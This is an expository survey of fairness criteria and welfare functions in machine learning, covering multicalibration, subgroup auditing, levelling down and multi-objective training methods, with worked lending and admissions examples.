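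Binns is right that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups need not rest on different principles. But adjusting the measure of similarity between people can do two different things, and his lending example contains both. If bank clerks were more lenient about men's late payments, the records make women look like worse risks than they are, and an adjustment makes the predictions more accurate. If women miss more payments because more of them are single parents with unpredictable costs, the prediction may be correct. An adjustment then changes who bears the cost of the risk without changing the risk. A man who is refused a loan because of that adjustment can still object, and redefining similarity does not answer his objection.

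The gap between A and B may also have mixed causes. If injustice explains half of it, the corresponding thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45, which approve about 56% of A and 44% of B and fit neither row of the table. A group-wide adjustment also benefits members who never faced the disadvantage. Binns accepts that even an individually fair model generalises about people who share the same features, so it does not judge anyone entirely on their own case.

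*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders put weight on either kind of distance. One of its measures matches people across groups who have similar estimated merit, and another first shifts the disadvantaged group's baseline by a constant. The matching was inspired by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's report that his Apple Card credit limit was ten times his wife's, although their finances were similar. Both measures average the ratio of the two predictions over all matched pairs, so one pair with a ratio of 0.5 and another with 1.5 would average to perfect parity. Dwork's condition protects individuals much more strongly because it has to hold for every pair.

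### Methods that pursue both

Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for research that combines group and individual fairness in one framework, and tabulated 16 works, including Binns's essay. Nine train a model with penalties for unfairness, typically one for gaps between groups and another for treating similar people differently. Changing the weights on these penalties produces a range of compromises, and sometimes both kinds of fairness improve together.

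The review found little guidance on how to choose the weights. Only one of the works systematically analysed the trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and computation. Most methods also require data on everyone's group membership during training, which organisations often lack. Only 56% of the works have public code. According to the review's table of datasets, nine works used the Adult census data, nine a German credit dataset and eight COMPAS. These datasets are a narrow basis for predicting how the methods would perform elsewhere.

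### Fair by race, fair by sex, unfair to Black women

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves only Black men and white women in a population split evenly by race and sex.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex can both show equal approval rates even when nobody in two of the four combinations of race and sex is approved. If the true outcome is unrelated to race and sex, false positive rates are also equal by race and by sex. This problem is called "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

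This can happen unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues, which found that common fairness algorithms often satisfied their constraints for each attribute separately but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes.

An auditor cannot insist on equality for every conceivable group, since any imperfect rule is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a family of groups in advance, such as all combinations of certain attributes. They measure each violation as the group's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. For Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. (For false positive rates, the share counts only group members without the outcome.)

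With many protected attributes, there are too many groups to check one by one. An auditor can instead train a second model to predict the lender's decisions from those attributes alone. If it predicts them better than a constant guess, the people it picks out form a group with an unusual approval rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is essentially equivalent to this learning problem. No efficient method is likely to solve it in every case, but ordinary regression often works. Finding such a group proves a violation, but the search can miss one that exists.

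Their training method sets two algorithms, a learner and an auditor, against each other:

1. The learner finds the classifier with the lowest error plus penalties, using the average of the auditor's past penalties.
2. The auditor examines the mixture of all classifiers so far and looks for the group with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds the tolerance, the auditor penalises it.
3. After many rounds, the system makes decisions by drawing at random from the learner's classifiers.

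If both algorithms could solve their own problems perfectly, one version would provably need only a reasonable number of steps to come close to the most accurate mixture within the tolerance. The simpler version that Kearns and colleagues tested is guaranteed to do so eventually, but with no limit on the number of steps.

They tested it on 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and defining groups by 18 mostly race-related attributes. Always predicting low crime gives an error of about 30%. The method's error ranged from 12%, when the largest detected violation was 0.025, to 21%, when none was detected. Removing every violation that the auditor could find therefore halved the method's improvement over always predicting low crime. These figures come from the training data, so they do not show how well the method would do on new communities.

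### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that such a score exists for any collection of large groups, and that it needs to be only slightly more complex than the groups' descriptions.

One way to construct such a score is to correct it repeatedly. The lender gave 500 applicants in A a score of 0.8, and 400 of them would repay. Suppose 200 of the 500 are women, of whom 130 would repay, and 300 are men, of whom 270 would. The score is calibrated for A as a whole, but it is too high for the women and too low for the men. The lender changes the women's scores to 0.65 and the men's to 0.9, then looks for another group and score level where predictions and outcomes differ.

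Correcting the scores for one group may disturb another group's scores, but the process still ends. Each correction reduces the average squared error by the share of people affected multiplied by the square of the gap. Suppose all scores start at 0.5, and each correction affects at least 1% of people and closes a gap of at least 5 percentage points. The average squared error starts at 0.25 and falls by at least 0.000025 each time. There can therefore be at most 10,000 corrections.

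Multicalibration guarantees that a score means the same thing in every listed group, but it does not equalise approval or error rates. Calibration and separation still conflict wherever two subgroups have different base rates. A lender can even satisfy multicalibration while rejecting everyone in a subgroup. If 40% of Black women would repay, the lender could give all of them a score of 0.4 and refuse them all at a threshold of 0.5. That score is calibrated for every group defined by race and sex. The list would also need groups defined by, say, income or payment history to make the lender distinguish between better and worse risks among Black women.

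### How small can the groups be?

Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. If 10,000 people are spread evenly across them, each cell has about ten. An approval rate of 50% measured on ten people has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so an auditor could not reliably distinguish it from 30%. Broader groups are much easier to check because they are larger. A group defined by only two of the attributes would have about 2,500 members.

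Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed to audit all these groups grows with the number of attributes, which is far smaller than the number of groups. This is possible because their measure gives little weight to small groups. A group of ten people contributes at most 0.001 to the measure, even if the lender refuses them all. With a tolerance of 0.025, the lender could treat any group smaller than 2.5% of the population however it liked. Lowering the tolerance would protect smaller groups, but the audit would need more data.

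In *APFEx*, by contrast, Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025) count every combination of attributes equally, however few people it contains. During training, their method penalises the average gap between all pairs of combinations in rates of positive predictions, true positive rates or both. It uses smooth approximations of these rates and switches between three ways of balancing fairness against accuracy. They present it as the first method to optimise fairness over combinations of attributes, although Kearns and colleagues did so eight years earlier.

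They tested it on five datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. On four of them, the versions that penalise gaps between combinations eliminated those gaps, probably because the models gave everyone the same answer. Two versions were 45.8% and 54.2% accurate on COMPAS, and 42.4% and 57.6% on heart disease data. Each pair adds up to 100%, as it would if one version predicted "yes" for everybody and the other "no". A model trained only for accuracy reached 65.1% on COMPAS and 82.2% on the heart disease data.

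The fifth dataset, of celebrity photographs, is more informative. The task was to predict whether a person was smiling, with gender and hair colour as the protected attributes. The fairest version was 84.9% accurate, compared with 85.9% for the model trained only for accuracy. The fairer model's largest gaps were 2.5 percentage points in positive prediction rates and 0.6 points in true positive rates, while the accuracy-only model had gaps of about 20 points in both. An earlier method that penalises each attribute separately came close, with 84.2% accuracy and gaps of 3.4 and 0.7 points, though those gaps may not cover combinations of attributes.

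This dataset has more than 200,000 photographs, so each combination includes enough people to measure such gaps. The heart dataset has 303 patients, with about 45 in the test set, so even four equal combinations would have only about 11 test patients each.

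## How can several parties' interests be combined into one measure?

A lender can use the criteria discussed so far to identify which differences between people to avoid, but not to decide whether a large gain for one group is worth a small loss for another. It can use a welfare function to decide this, but the answer depends on which function it uses.

Suppose an organisation has to choose between three policies that affect two people, Ana and Carl. Policy P gives Ana a utility of 10 and Carl a utility of 2, written (10, 2). Policy Q gives them (6, 5), and policy R gives them (4, 4). Ana and Carl could also stand for two groups, with the group averages as utilities.

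### The main rules

The **sum**, or utilitarian rule, picks P. It ignores who gets what, so it would be just as happy with (12, 0).

**Max-min** picks Q, where the worse-off person has 5. It depends only on the worst-off person's outcome, so it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally. **Leximin** also compares the worst-off first, but it breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on. It therefore ranks (4, 9) higher.

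The **Nash product** multiplies the utilities and also picks Q. Under this rule, doubling one person's utility exactly offsets halving another's. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* describes it as replacing the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the product.

The **generalised Gini function** sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights, and adds the results. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Q scores 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 6 = 5.33. Equal weights rank policies as the sum does, and weights of 1 and 0 give max-min. In this example, Q scores higher than P once the weight on the worse-off person exceeds 4/7.

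A rule that only **minimises the gap** picks R, although Q is better for both people.

| Rule | P (10, 2) | Q (6, 5) | R (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 8 | P |
| Max-min | 2 | 5 | 4 | Q |
| Nash product | 20 | 30 | 16 | Q |
| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4 | Q |
| Smallest gap | 8 | 1 | 0 | R |

### Between the sum and max-min

The *alpha-fair* family connects several of these rules through one number, α, which is zero or more:

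W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that this formula is the sum when α is 0, ranks options like the Nash product when α is 1, and approaches max-min as α grows. A small gain for someone with utility u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. Under policy P, a small gain for Carl therefore counts 5 times as much as the same gain for Ana when α is 1, and 25 times as much when α is 2. As α rises past about 0.34, the choice switches from P to Q.

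Every alpha-fair function with α above 0 gives extra weight to the worse-off and is therefore *prioritarian*. Prioritarians care about how badly off Carl is, but not about the gap between him and Ana as such, so they always prefer Q to R.

Group averages can hide inequality within a group. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) therefore applies an alpha-fair function twice, once among the members of each group and once across the groups' scores.

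A *sufficientarian* rule sets a floor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to each group's expected utility. A floor of 3 rules out only P, while no policy meets a floor of 7. If the organisation then tries to get as many people as possible above 7, it picks P, the most unequal policy, because Ana is the only person any policy can get above that floor.

### Properties that separate the rules

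Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define three properties that a fair welfare function should have:

- **Efficiency:** an option scores higher than any option it Pareto-dominates.
- **Impartiality:** swapping people's utilities does not change the score, so (10, 2) and (2, 10) are equally good.
- **Preference for equalising transfers:** the score rises when utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

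A fourth property, **independence of units**, requires that multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive constant does not change the ranking. All the rules in the table below are impartial, but they differ on the other three properties.

| Rule | Efficiency | Prefers equalising transfers | Independent of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No, it is indifferent | No |
| Max-min | Only if the worst-off gain | Only if the worst-off gain | No |
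| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product (positive utilities) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gini with decreasing positive weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smallest gap (two people) | No | Yes | No |

For example, moving 3 units from Ana to Carl turns P into (7, 5). The sum stays at 12, while the Nash product rises from 20 to 35.

Measures of inequality alone fail efficiency because they can get worse when one party gains and nobody loses. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a move from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which lowers two common equality scores, Jain's index and one minus the Gini index. The Gini index measures only inequality, unlike the generalised Gini function, which also rises when anybody gains.

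These properties don't determine how to treat chance. Suppose a coin toss decides between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both people have an expected utility of 5, so max-min applied to expected utilities ranks the toss above R. But one of them always ends up with 0, so max-min applied to the outcomes ranks R higher. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the first approach properly guarantees fairness. That is reasonable when a system makes many decisions and luck evens out across them. For a single large decision, the loser may care more about the outcome than about having had an equal chance.

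### Can we compare Ana's utility with Carl's?

Suppose we now measure Carl's utility in units a tenth of the size, so that all his numbers are ten times larger. The policies become (10, 20), (6, 50) and (4, 40). Carl is no better off, but max-min switches from Q to P because Ana now has the lower number under every policy. The sum switches from P to Q, and the smallest-gap rule switches from R to P. The Nash product still picks Q, because every product is ten times larger. The Gini rule also still picks Q, but it would pick P if Ana's numbers were ten times larger instead.

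Adding two people's utilities makes sense only if a unit of gain means the same for both, and max-min makes sense only if their utility levels are comparable. For example, a platform may measure readers' utility in clicks and authors' in dollars. Someone must decide how many clicks are worth a dollar before the platform can meaningfully add those numbers or take the lower one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions if it uses only individuals' rankings of the options, without comparing well-being between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to use richer information about well-being, including such comparisons.

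A decision-maker who states no weights still weighs people's interests implicitly. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that the decisions of any trained classifier maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities for some set of weights. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much they gain from a positive decision. If approval is worth 10 to one applicant and 2 to another, a system that treats the two approvals as equally valuable gives the second applicant five times the weight. Finding the weights shows whose interests a decision favours, but it does not justify the decision, because such weights always exist.

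The Nash product seems to avoid the problem, but it has two limitations. First, it can't reflect how much people need something. If Carl's numbers were ten times larger because he really did gain ten times as much, the ranking would still be the same. Second, it depends on where zero is. If we add 10 to all of Carl's utilities, the products become 120, 90 and 56, and P wins.

Bargaining theory deals with the zero point by measuring gains from what each party would have without an agreement. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply this to groups that have to share one prediction model. Without an agreement, each group would get a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. They propose to maximise the lowest *relative improvement*:

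relative improvement = (baseline loss − actual loss) / (baseline loss − lowest loss the group could have)

This is a version of a rule by the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. It does not depend on units or zero points, and it never leaves a group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is one of the available models.

Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret, an existing method, minimises the largest shortfall from a group's possible improvement. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%. If the possible improvements are 1 and 0.1, the shortfalls are 0.18 and 0.174, which are almost equal under this method. Maximising the lowest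 relative improvement, meaning the share of its possible improvement that a group receives, gave both groups 57%.

Such differences are common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of a US state, a pair of groups and a single predictor such as age or education. In 26% of them, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has a weakness, because adding a policy that nobody would choose can change its result. In the choice between P, Q and R, with a utility of 0 as the baseline, Ana can get at most 10 and Carl at most 5. Q gives them 60% and 100% of these maximums, so it wins with a minimum of 60%, compared with 40% for P and R. Adding a fourth policy, (30, 0), raises Ana's maximum to 30. Q then gives her only 20% of her maximum, so the rule switches to P, which gives her 33% and Carl 40%. The Nash product still picks Q. However,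 the Nash product can make a group worse off when a more flexible model becomes available, even if the other groups' best possible results have not changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule never does that with two groups.

Han and colleagues do not claim that their rule is always best. They suggest choosing the properties that matter in a given application and then using the rule that has them. Giving every group the same percentage of its possible improvement is also a value judgement. If a group has almost nothing to gain, giving it 57% of its possible improvement may not justify a large loss to another group.

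### Can more equality make everyone worse off?

Moving from Q to R closes the gap and hurts both Ana and Carl. Hu and Chen show that a learning algorithm with a fairness constraint can do the same thing.

Hu and Chen use a support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between the people it approves and the people it refuses. The constraint limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary, a measure of how strongly the two vary together, to at most ε, so a lower ε is stricter. They assume that approval benefits everyone who gets it, so a group's welfare is the share of its members who are approved.

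When the constraint affects the result, tightening it always increases the learner's loss. But it restricts distances rather than approvals, so what happens to people is hard to predict:

1. Over some ranges of ε, the boundary moves without changing anyone's decision. The learner loses and nobody gains.
2. At certain values, a person moves from one side to the other. If someone loses their approval, that person's group is worse off, the other group gains nothing, and the learner loses too.
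3. Several such steps can affect members of both groups. In the Adult census data, with men and women as the groups, Hu and Chen found stricter constraints that left both groups and the learner worse off.

Someone who always prefers the classifier with the smaller disparity will therefore sometimes choose one that is worse for everyone. The result does not show how often this happens. It also depends on approval always being good for the applicant, which is doubtful for loans that people cannot repay.

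### In defence of equality

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the *levelling-down objection* in a 1991 lecture. If equality is good in itself, then the more equal outcome R is better than Q in at least one respect, even though it is worse for everybody, which critics find absurd.

Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, holds that inequality is bad when, and because, it is unfair. In *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), he gives the example of a child who gets one piece of candy while another gets two, and who immediately says that this is unfair. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the levelling down objection assumes an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for someone. That assumption is open to doubt, since many people would think it unjust for cruel people to prosper while kind people suffer, even if making the cruel people worse off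 would help nobody.

Most egalitarians also value other things, including welfare, so they can say that R is fairer than Q but worse overall. We can express this as the sum minus λ times the gap, where λ is the importance of equality. P then scores 12 − 8λ, Q scores 11 − λ and R scores 8. Q beats P if λ exceeds 1/7, but R beats Q only if λ exceeds 3, which means that removing one unit of inequality is worth more than three units of total welfare. For two people, any λ between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking as a generalised Gini function. For example, a λ of 1/3 corresponds to the weights 2/3 and 1/3. With such a λ, someone can value equality for its own sake and never level down.

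Another defence of levelling down is that the utilities leave something out. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, oppose most levelling down but accept it when it removes an entrenched advantage or serves as a temporary protest. For example, US colleges have long spent much more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to raise everyone to that level, so some cuts to men's programmes may be necessary. As an example of protest, Benton County in Oregon responded to a lawsuit over same-sex marriage by refusing marriage licences to everyone until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled.

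In both cases, the disadvantaged group is supposed to benefit later, so not everyone loses once those later benefits are counted. But equal treatment can also be used to refuse change. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black residents still had no pool to use, and the closure showed that the city preferred closing its pools to letting Black and white residents share them.

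Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers on fair machine learning rarely provide the evidence that such a justification requires. This evidence would be especially hard to find in medicine. Missing more cancers in men does not help women, because diagnosing one group accurately does not prevent accurate diagnosis of the other. They propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require, for instance, that the system detect at least a certain share of cancers in every group. These constraints apply a guaranteed minimum to error rates, so making the better-served group worse off does not help to satisfy them. However, detecting more cancers usually means more false alarms.

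### Equalising welfare instead of error rates

Another approach puts welfare into the constraint. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies a regulator that requires a bank to give two groups the same average utility. Two familiar criteria are special cases of this requirement. If every loan is worth 1 to the borrower, equal welfare is independence. If loans are worth something only to people who repay, and the regulator divides each group's total utility by the number who would repay, equal welfare is equal opportunity.

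If the regulator knows people's utilities, the equal-welfare constraint never hurts the worse-off group. The bank's maximum profit from each group rises with the group's welfare up to the level the bank would choose freely, then falls. When both groups must have the same welfare, the most profitable level is therefore no lower than the one the bank would have chosen for the worse-off group and no higher than the one it would have chosen for the better-off group.

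Hu and Chen study a different setting, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. The bank here knows each applicant's chance of repaying, can set a separate threshold for each group, and has to equalise welfare itself. Hu and Chen's learner has one boundary and a constraint on distances from it. The harm to both groups therefore seems to come from constraining a substitute for welfare, rather than from requiring equality.

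The protection can fail if the regulator is wrong about what people want. Suppose a bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 2/3. Two groups, M and N, have 420 applicants each. This is Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, scaled up to whole numbers of people:

| | Group M | Group N |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 280 with a 75% chance of repaying, 140 with a 25% chance | 140 certain to repay, 280 certain to default |
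| Loans without a constraint | 280 | 140 |
| Share of repayers who get a loan | 210 of 245 (86%) | 140 of 140 (100%) |
| Loans under equal opportunity | 280 | 120 |

If everyone values a loan equally, N is worse off because it gets half as many loans as M. But the regulator thinks only people who repay benefit from a loan, so it concludes that M is worse off and imposes equal opportunity. The bank could comply by lending to M's remaining 140 applicants, which would lose it 175, or by refusing 20 reliable borrowers in N, which would cost it only 20. It chooses to refuse the borrowers in N, which reduces that group's loans further.

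Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint cannot hurt the worse-off group as long as the regulator correctly identifies which group that is, which does not require exact utilities. If the regulator's estimates of people's utilities are all within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, it can identify the worse-off group when one group's estimated welfare is more than 2.25 times the other's. The proof assumes that borrowers benefit from loans on average, so the result may not hold for predatory lending.

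### When places are limited

Max-min can greatly reduce total utility when a decision-maker has a fixed number of places and knows more about one group than another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, define a group's utility as the number of successful allocations per member, such as the share of its patients who get a specialist appointment and turn out to need it. If extra places would help any group, max-min equalises the groups' utilities. When the groups also have equal base rates, this is the same as equal opportunity.

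Suppose a programme for gifted children has 100 places and takes children from two groups of equal size. The selectors have good records for one group, and 80% of the children they choose from it are suited to the programme. They have poor records for the other group, and only 20% of the children they choose from it are suited. For simplicity, assume these rates stay the same however many children they choose.

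| Rule | Places for the well-documented group | Places for the other group | Suited children admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Nash product | 50 | 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Max-min | 20 | 80 | 16 + 16 = 32 |

Max-min gives most of the places to the group that the selectors know least about, because they must admit more children from it to find each suited one. If only 1% of the children they chose from that group were suited, max-min would give it about 99 places, and the programme would admit 2 suited children in total. The Nash product would still split the places equally and admit about 40 suited children. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, for two groups of equal size and a calibrated predictor, the Nash product always achieves at least half as many successes as maximising the sum.

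They also propose *achievable equal opportunity*, which divides each group's successes by the number it would have if it received every place. In the example, this also leads to an equal split, with each group getting half of what it could have had. This is again relative improvement, with no places as the baseline. With m groups, it keeps at least 1/m of the best possible total if the decision-maker can choose a separate selection rule for each group.

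Better information would also reduce the conflict. If the selectors could raise their success rate in the poorly documented group from 20% to 60%, they would admit about 69 suited children under max-min instead of 32.

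## How do learning algorithms balance competing objectives?

A welfare function ranks models once their results are known, but a lender also has to find a good model among all those it could train. Standard training software searches for one by lowering a single number, the loss, in many small steps. If there are several losses, such as one for each group, or one for prediction errors and another for unfairness, the designer can combine them into a single number (*scalarisation*) or change how the software chooses each step.

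### Weighted sums, limits and the Chebyshev rule

A **weighted sum** multiplies each loss by a weight and adds the results. To use it, one only has to choose the weights and run ordinary training software. If all the weights are positive, the model with the lowest sum is Pareto-optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower sum. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over everyone, is the special case in which each group's weight is its share of the data.

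However, some Pareto-optimal models do not have the lowest weighted sum of losses for any choice of weights. Suppose the lender can choose between three models, with the losses for groups A and B shown in brackets.

| Rule | Model 1 (0, 10) | Model 2 (6, 6) | Model 3 (10, 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 or 3 |
| Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
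| Lowest loss for A, with B's at most 7 | Not allowed | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Chebyshev, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the weighted sums for the three models are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. The first or the last is always 5 or less, which is lower than model 2's sum of 6, so no weights select model 2, even though neither of the other models dominates it. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such results *unsupported*. In an experiment on two frontiers that curve this way, *SURF* (2026) reports that evenly spaced weights found only the two endpoints.

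In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) show that weighted sums reach the whole Pareto frontier if the losses are convex and the average of any two models' predictions is also an available model. They argue that neural networks meet the second condition because a large enough network can reproduce such an average. Common training losses are convex, but the number of wrong decisions is not.

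Weights can also be a poor way to express a preference. In the lending example of the first section, the frontier was a straight line from *Keep* (total 1,400, gap 2.1) to *Cut* (total 800, no gap). A lender that maximises the total minus λ times the gap chooses *Keep* if λ is below about 286 and *Cut* if it is above. A tiny change in λ near this threshold can therefore determine whether 300 people get loans, and no value of λ makes a compromise the only best choice.

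The **constraint method** optimises one objective and sets limits on the others. If the lender limits the gap to 1.05, it approves 350 applicants in A and earns 1,100. With suitable limits, this method can find any Pareto-optimal option, including model 2. But someone must set the limits before knowing how much they will worsen the optimised objective, and the optimisation problem is harder to solve. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, ran an existing constraint method with many evenly spaced limits, and 70–80% of the resulting models were dominated by others. When they used a non-convex measure of equal opportunity, the method produced no reasonable trade-offs.

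**Chebyshev scalarisation** measures how far each loss is above its ideal value, usually the lowest it could be if it were the only objective. It multiplies these distances by weights and minimises the largest result. With an ideal value of 0 for both groups, the method selects model 2 whenever A's weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. On the two curved frontiers in *SURF*, it found 16 distinct points.

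Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, explain that this rule can reach every part of a frontier, whatever its shape. However, its solutions are only guaranteed to be *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on every objective. If a model with losses (6, 3) were also available, it would score 3 under equal weights, the same as (6, 6), and the algorithm might return (6, 6), the worse model. The rule is also slow to optimise, because the largest term can switch abruptly from one loss to another. Reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps. A smoothed version helps, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found it the most robust of the scalarisations it tested on highly non-convex frontiers. If the ideal values are unknown, the algorithm also has to estimate them as it runs.

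Several fairness rules from the previous section are Chebyshev rules with different settings. Equal weights and ideal values of 0 give minimax loss. If each group's ideal is the lowest loss it could have, the rule becomes minimax regret. Dividing each group's shortfall by its possible improvement then gives the relative-improvement rule of Han and colleagues. An engineer who picks these settings for convenience therefore also chooses a principle of fairness.

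### Steps that lower every loss

The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each model parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite the gradient. When the gradients of two losses conflict, a step that lowers one loss can raise the other.

**Multi-gradient descent** looks for a step that lowers every loss. It finds the shortest weighted average of the losses' gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For example, if a model has two parameters and the gradients of its two losses are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the shortest average is (0.4, 0.8). A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses by about the same amount.

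1. With weight λ on the first gradient, the average is (2λ, 1 − λ).
2. Its squared length, 4λ² + (1 − λ)², is smallest when λ = 0.2, which gives the direction (0.4, 0.8).
3. The algorithm moves the parameters against this direction. The first loss falls at a rate of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the second at a rate of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Suppose two losses have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest weighted average of these gradients is (0.4, 0.8), and moving against it with a step size of 0.1 reduces both losses by about 0.08. Moving against the plain average, (1, 0.5), would reduce the first loss at a rate of 2 and the second at only 0.5. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) includes a proof that moving against the shortest average reduces every loss at a rate at least equal to that average's squared length, which here is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. A small enough step therefore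 reduces every loss unless the shortest average is zero.

The algorithm stops when some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. The model is then called *Pareto stationary*. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary, but the reverse is generally true only for convex losses. The losses of neural networks are usually not convex, so the algorithm may stop at a model even though one with very different parameters is better on some objectives and no worse on the others.

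Lowering both losses at the same rate can favor one over the other, depending on the units. If we measure the first loss in units a tenth of the size, its gradient becomes (20, 0) and the direction becomes roughly (0.05, 1). The first loss then falls at a rate of only 0.1 in the old units, compared with 1 for the second. Users of the basic method also can't control which compromise it reaches, because that depends on where the search starts. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) extends the method so that users can steer the result.

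### Building a whole frontier

Liu and Vicente use multi-gradient steps to map the frontier without choosing weights or limits in advance. Their algorithm starts with a list of five random models. In each round, it runs several short searches from every model on the list. Each search estimates the gradients from random batches of data, so searches from the same model produce different models. The algorithm then deletes every dominated model and repeats until it has 1,500 models or has taken 1,000 steps along any path.

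Gradient methods require smooth losses, but a gap in approval rates jumps whenever a person's decision switches between refusal and approval. Liu and Vicente therefore use a substitute based on covariance, like the one Hu and Chen analysed. On the Adult census data, their frontier shows that a model can nearly equalise men's and women's rates of positive predictions while losing about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

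The substitute worked less well on COMPAS. The most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of the white defendants who did not. At the other end of the frontier, where the substitute was zero, the rates were still 28% and 23%. Readers of such a frontier should check the actual rates, since a substitute of zero may not mean that the gap has closed.

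**Evolutionary search** typically maintains a population of models, creates new ones by randomly altering and combining them, and scores each on every objective. It keeps the models that no other model dominates, favoring those in sparsely covered parts of the frontier. Because it needs only scores, not gradients, it can use the real approval gap instead of a substitute, and it can find unsupported options such as model 2. However, after a limited number of rounds, the remaining models are not guaranteed to be close to the true frontier.

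According to Chen and colleagues, these methods work poorly for deep neural networks because a space of millions or billions of parameters is too large to explore without gradients. They are more promising when the designer has only a few numbers to choose, such as decision thresholds or group weights.

### Minimax training as a game

An organisation that wants the best result for the worst-off group does not need the whole Pareto frontier. Martinez and colleagues proposed *minimax Pareto fairness*, which selects the classifier with the lowest worst-group loss from among the Pareto-optimal ones. Requiring Pareto optimality breaks ties between classifiers with the same worst-group loss, so that no group is harmed without benefit to another.

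They also prove that a model with equal losses for all groups is never better for any group than the minimax model. This is because an equal-loss model whose common loss was lower than the minimax model's largest loss would have been the minimax choice. An organisation that must have equality can start from the minimax model and worsen the results of the better-served groups, which shows how much those groups lose under equality.

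The minimax algorithm trains a model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses, shifts weight towards the groups whose losses are still too high, and retrains. In a test on predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 89.5%, but 19.0% for the worst-served group. Giving all groups equal representation during training raised the worst-served group's accuracy to 66.8% and lowered the average to 79.4%. The minimax algorithm reached 72.6% for the worst-served group, with an average of 76.2%.

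These improvements are large partly because of how the groups were defined. The eight groups combined age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, and ordinary training performed poorly on patients who died. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from predicting more of the deaths rather than from closing gaps between demographic groups. On the Adult data, with men and women as the groups, the same method with logistic regression raised accuracy for men, the worse-served group, only from 80.5% to 81.0%.

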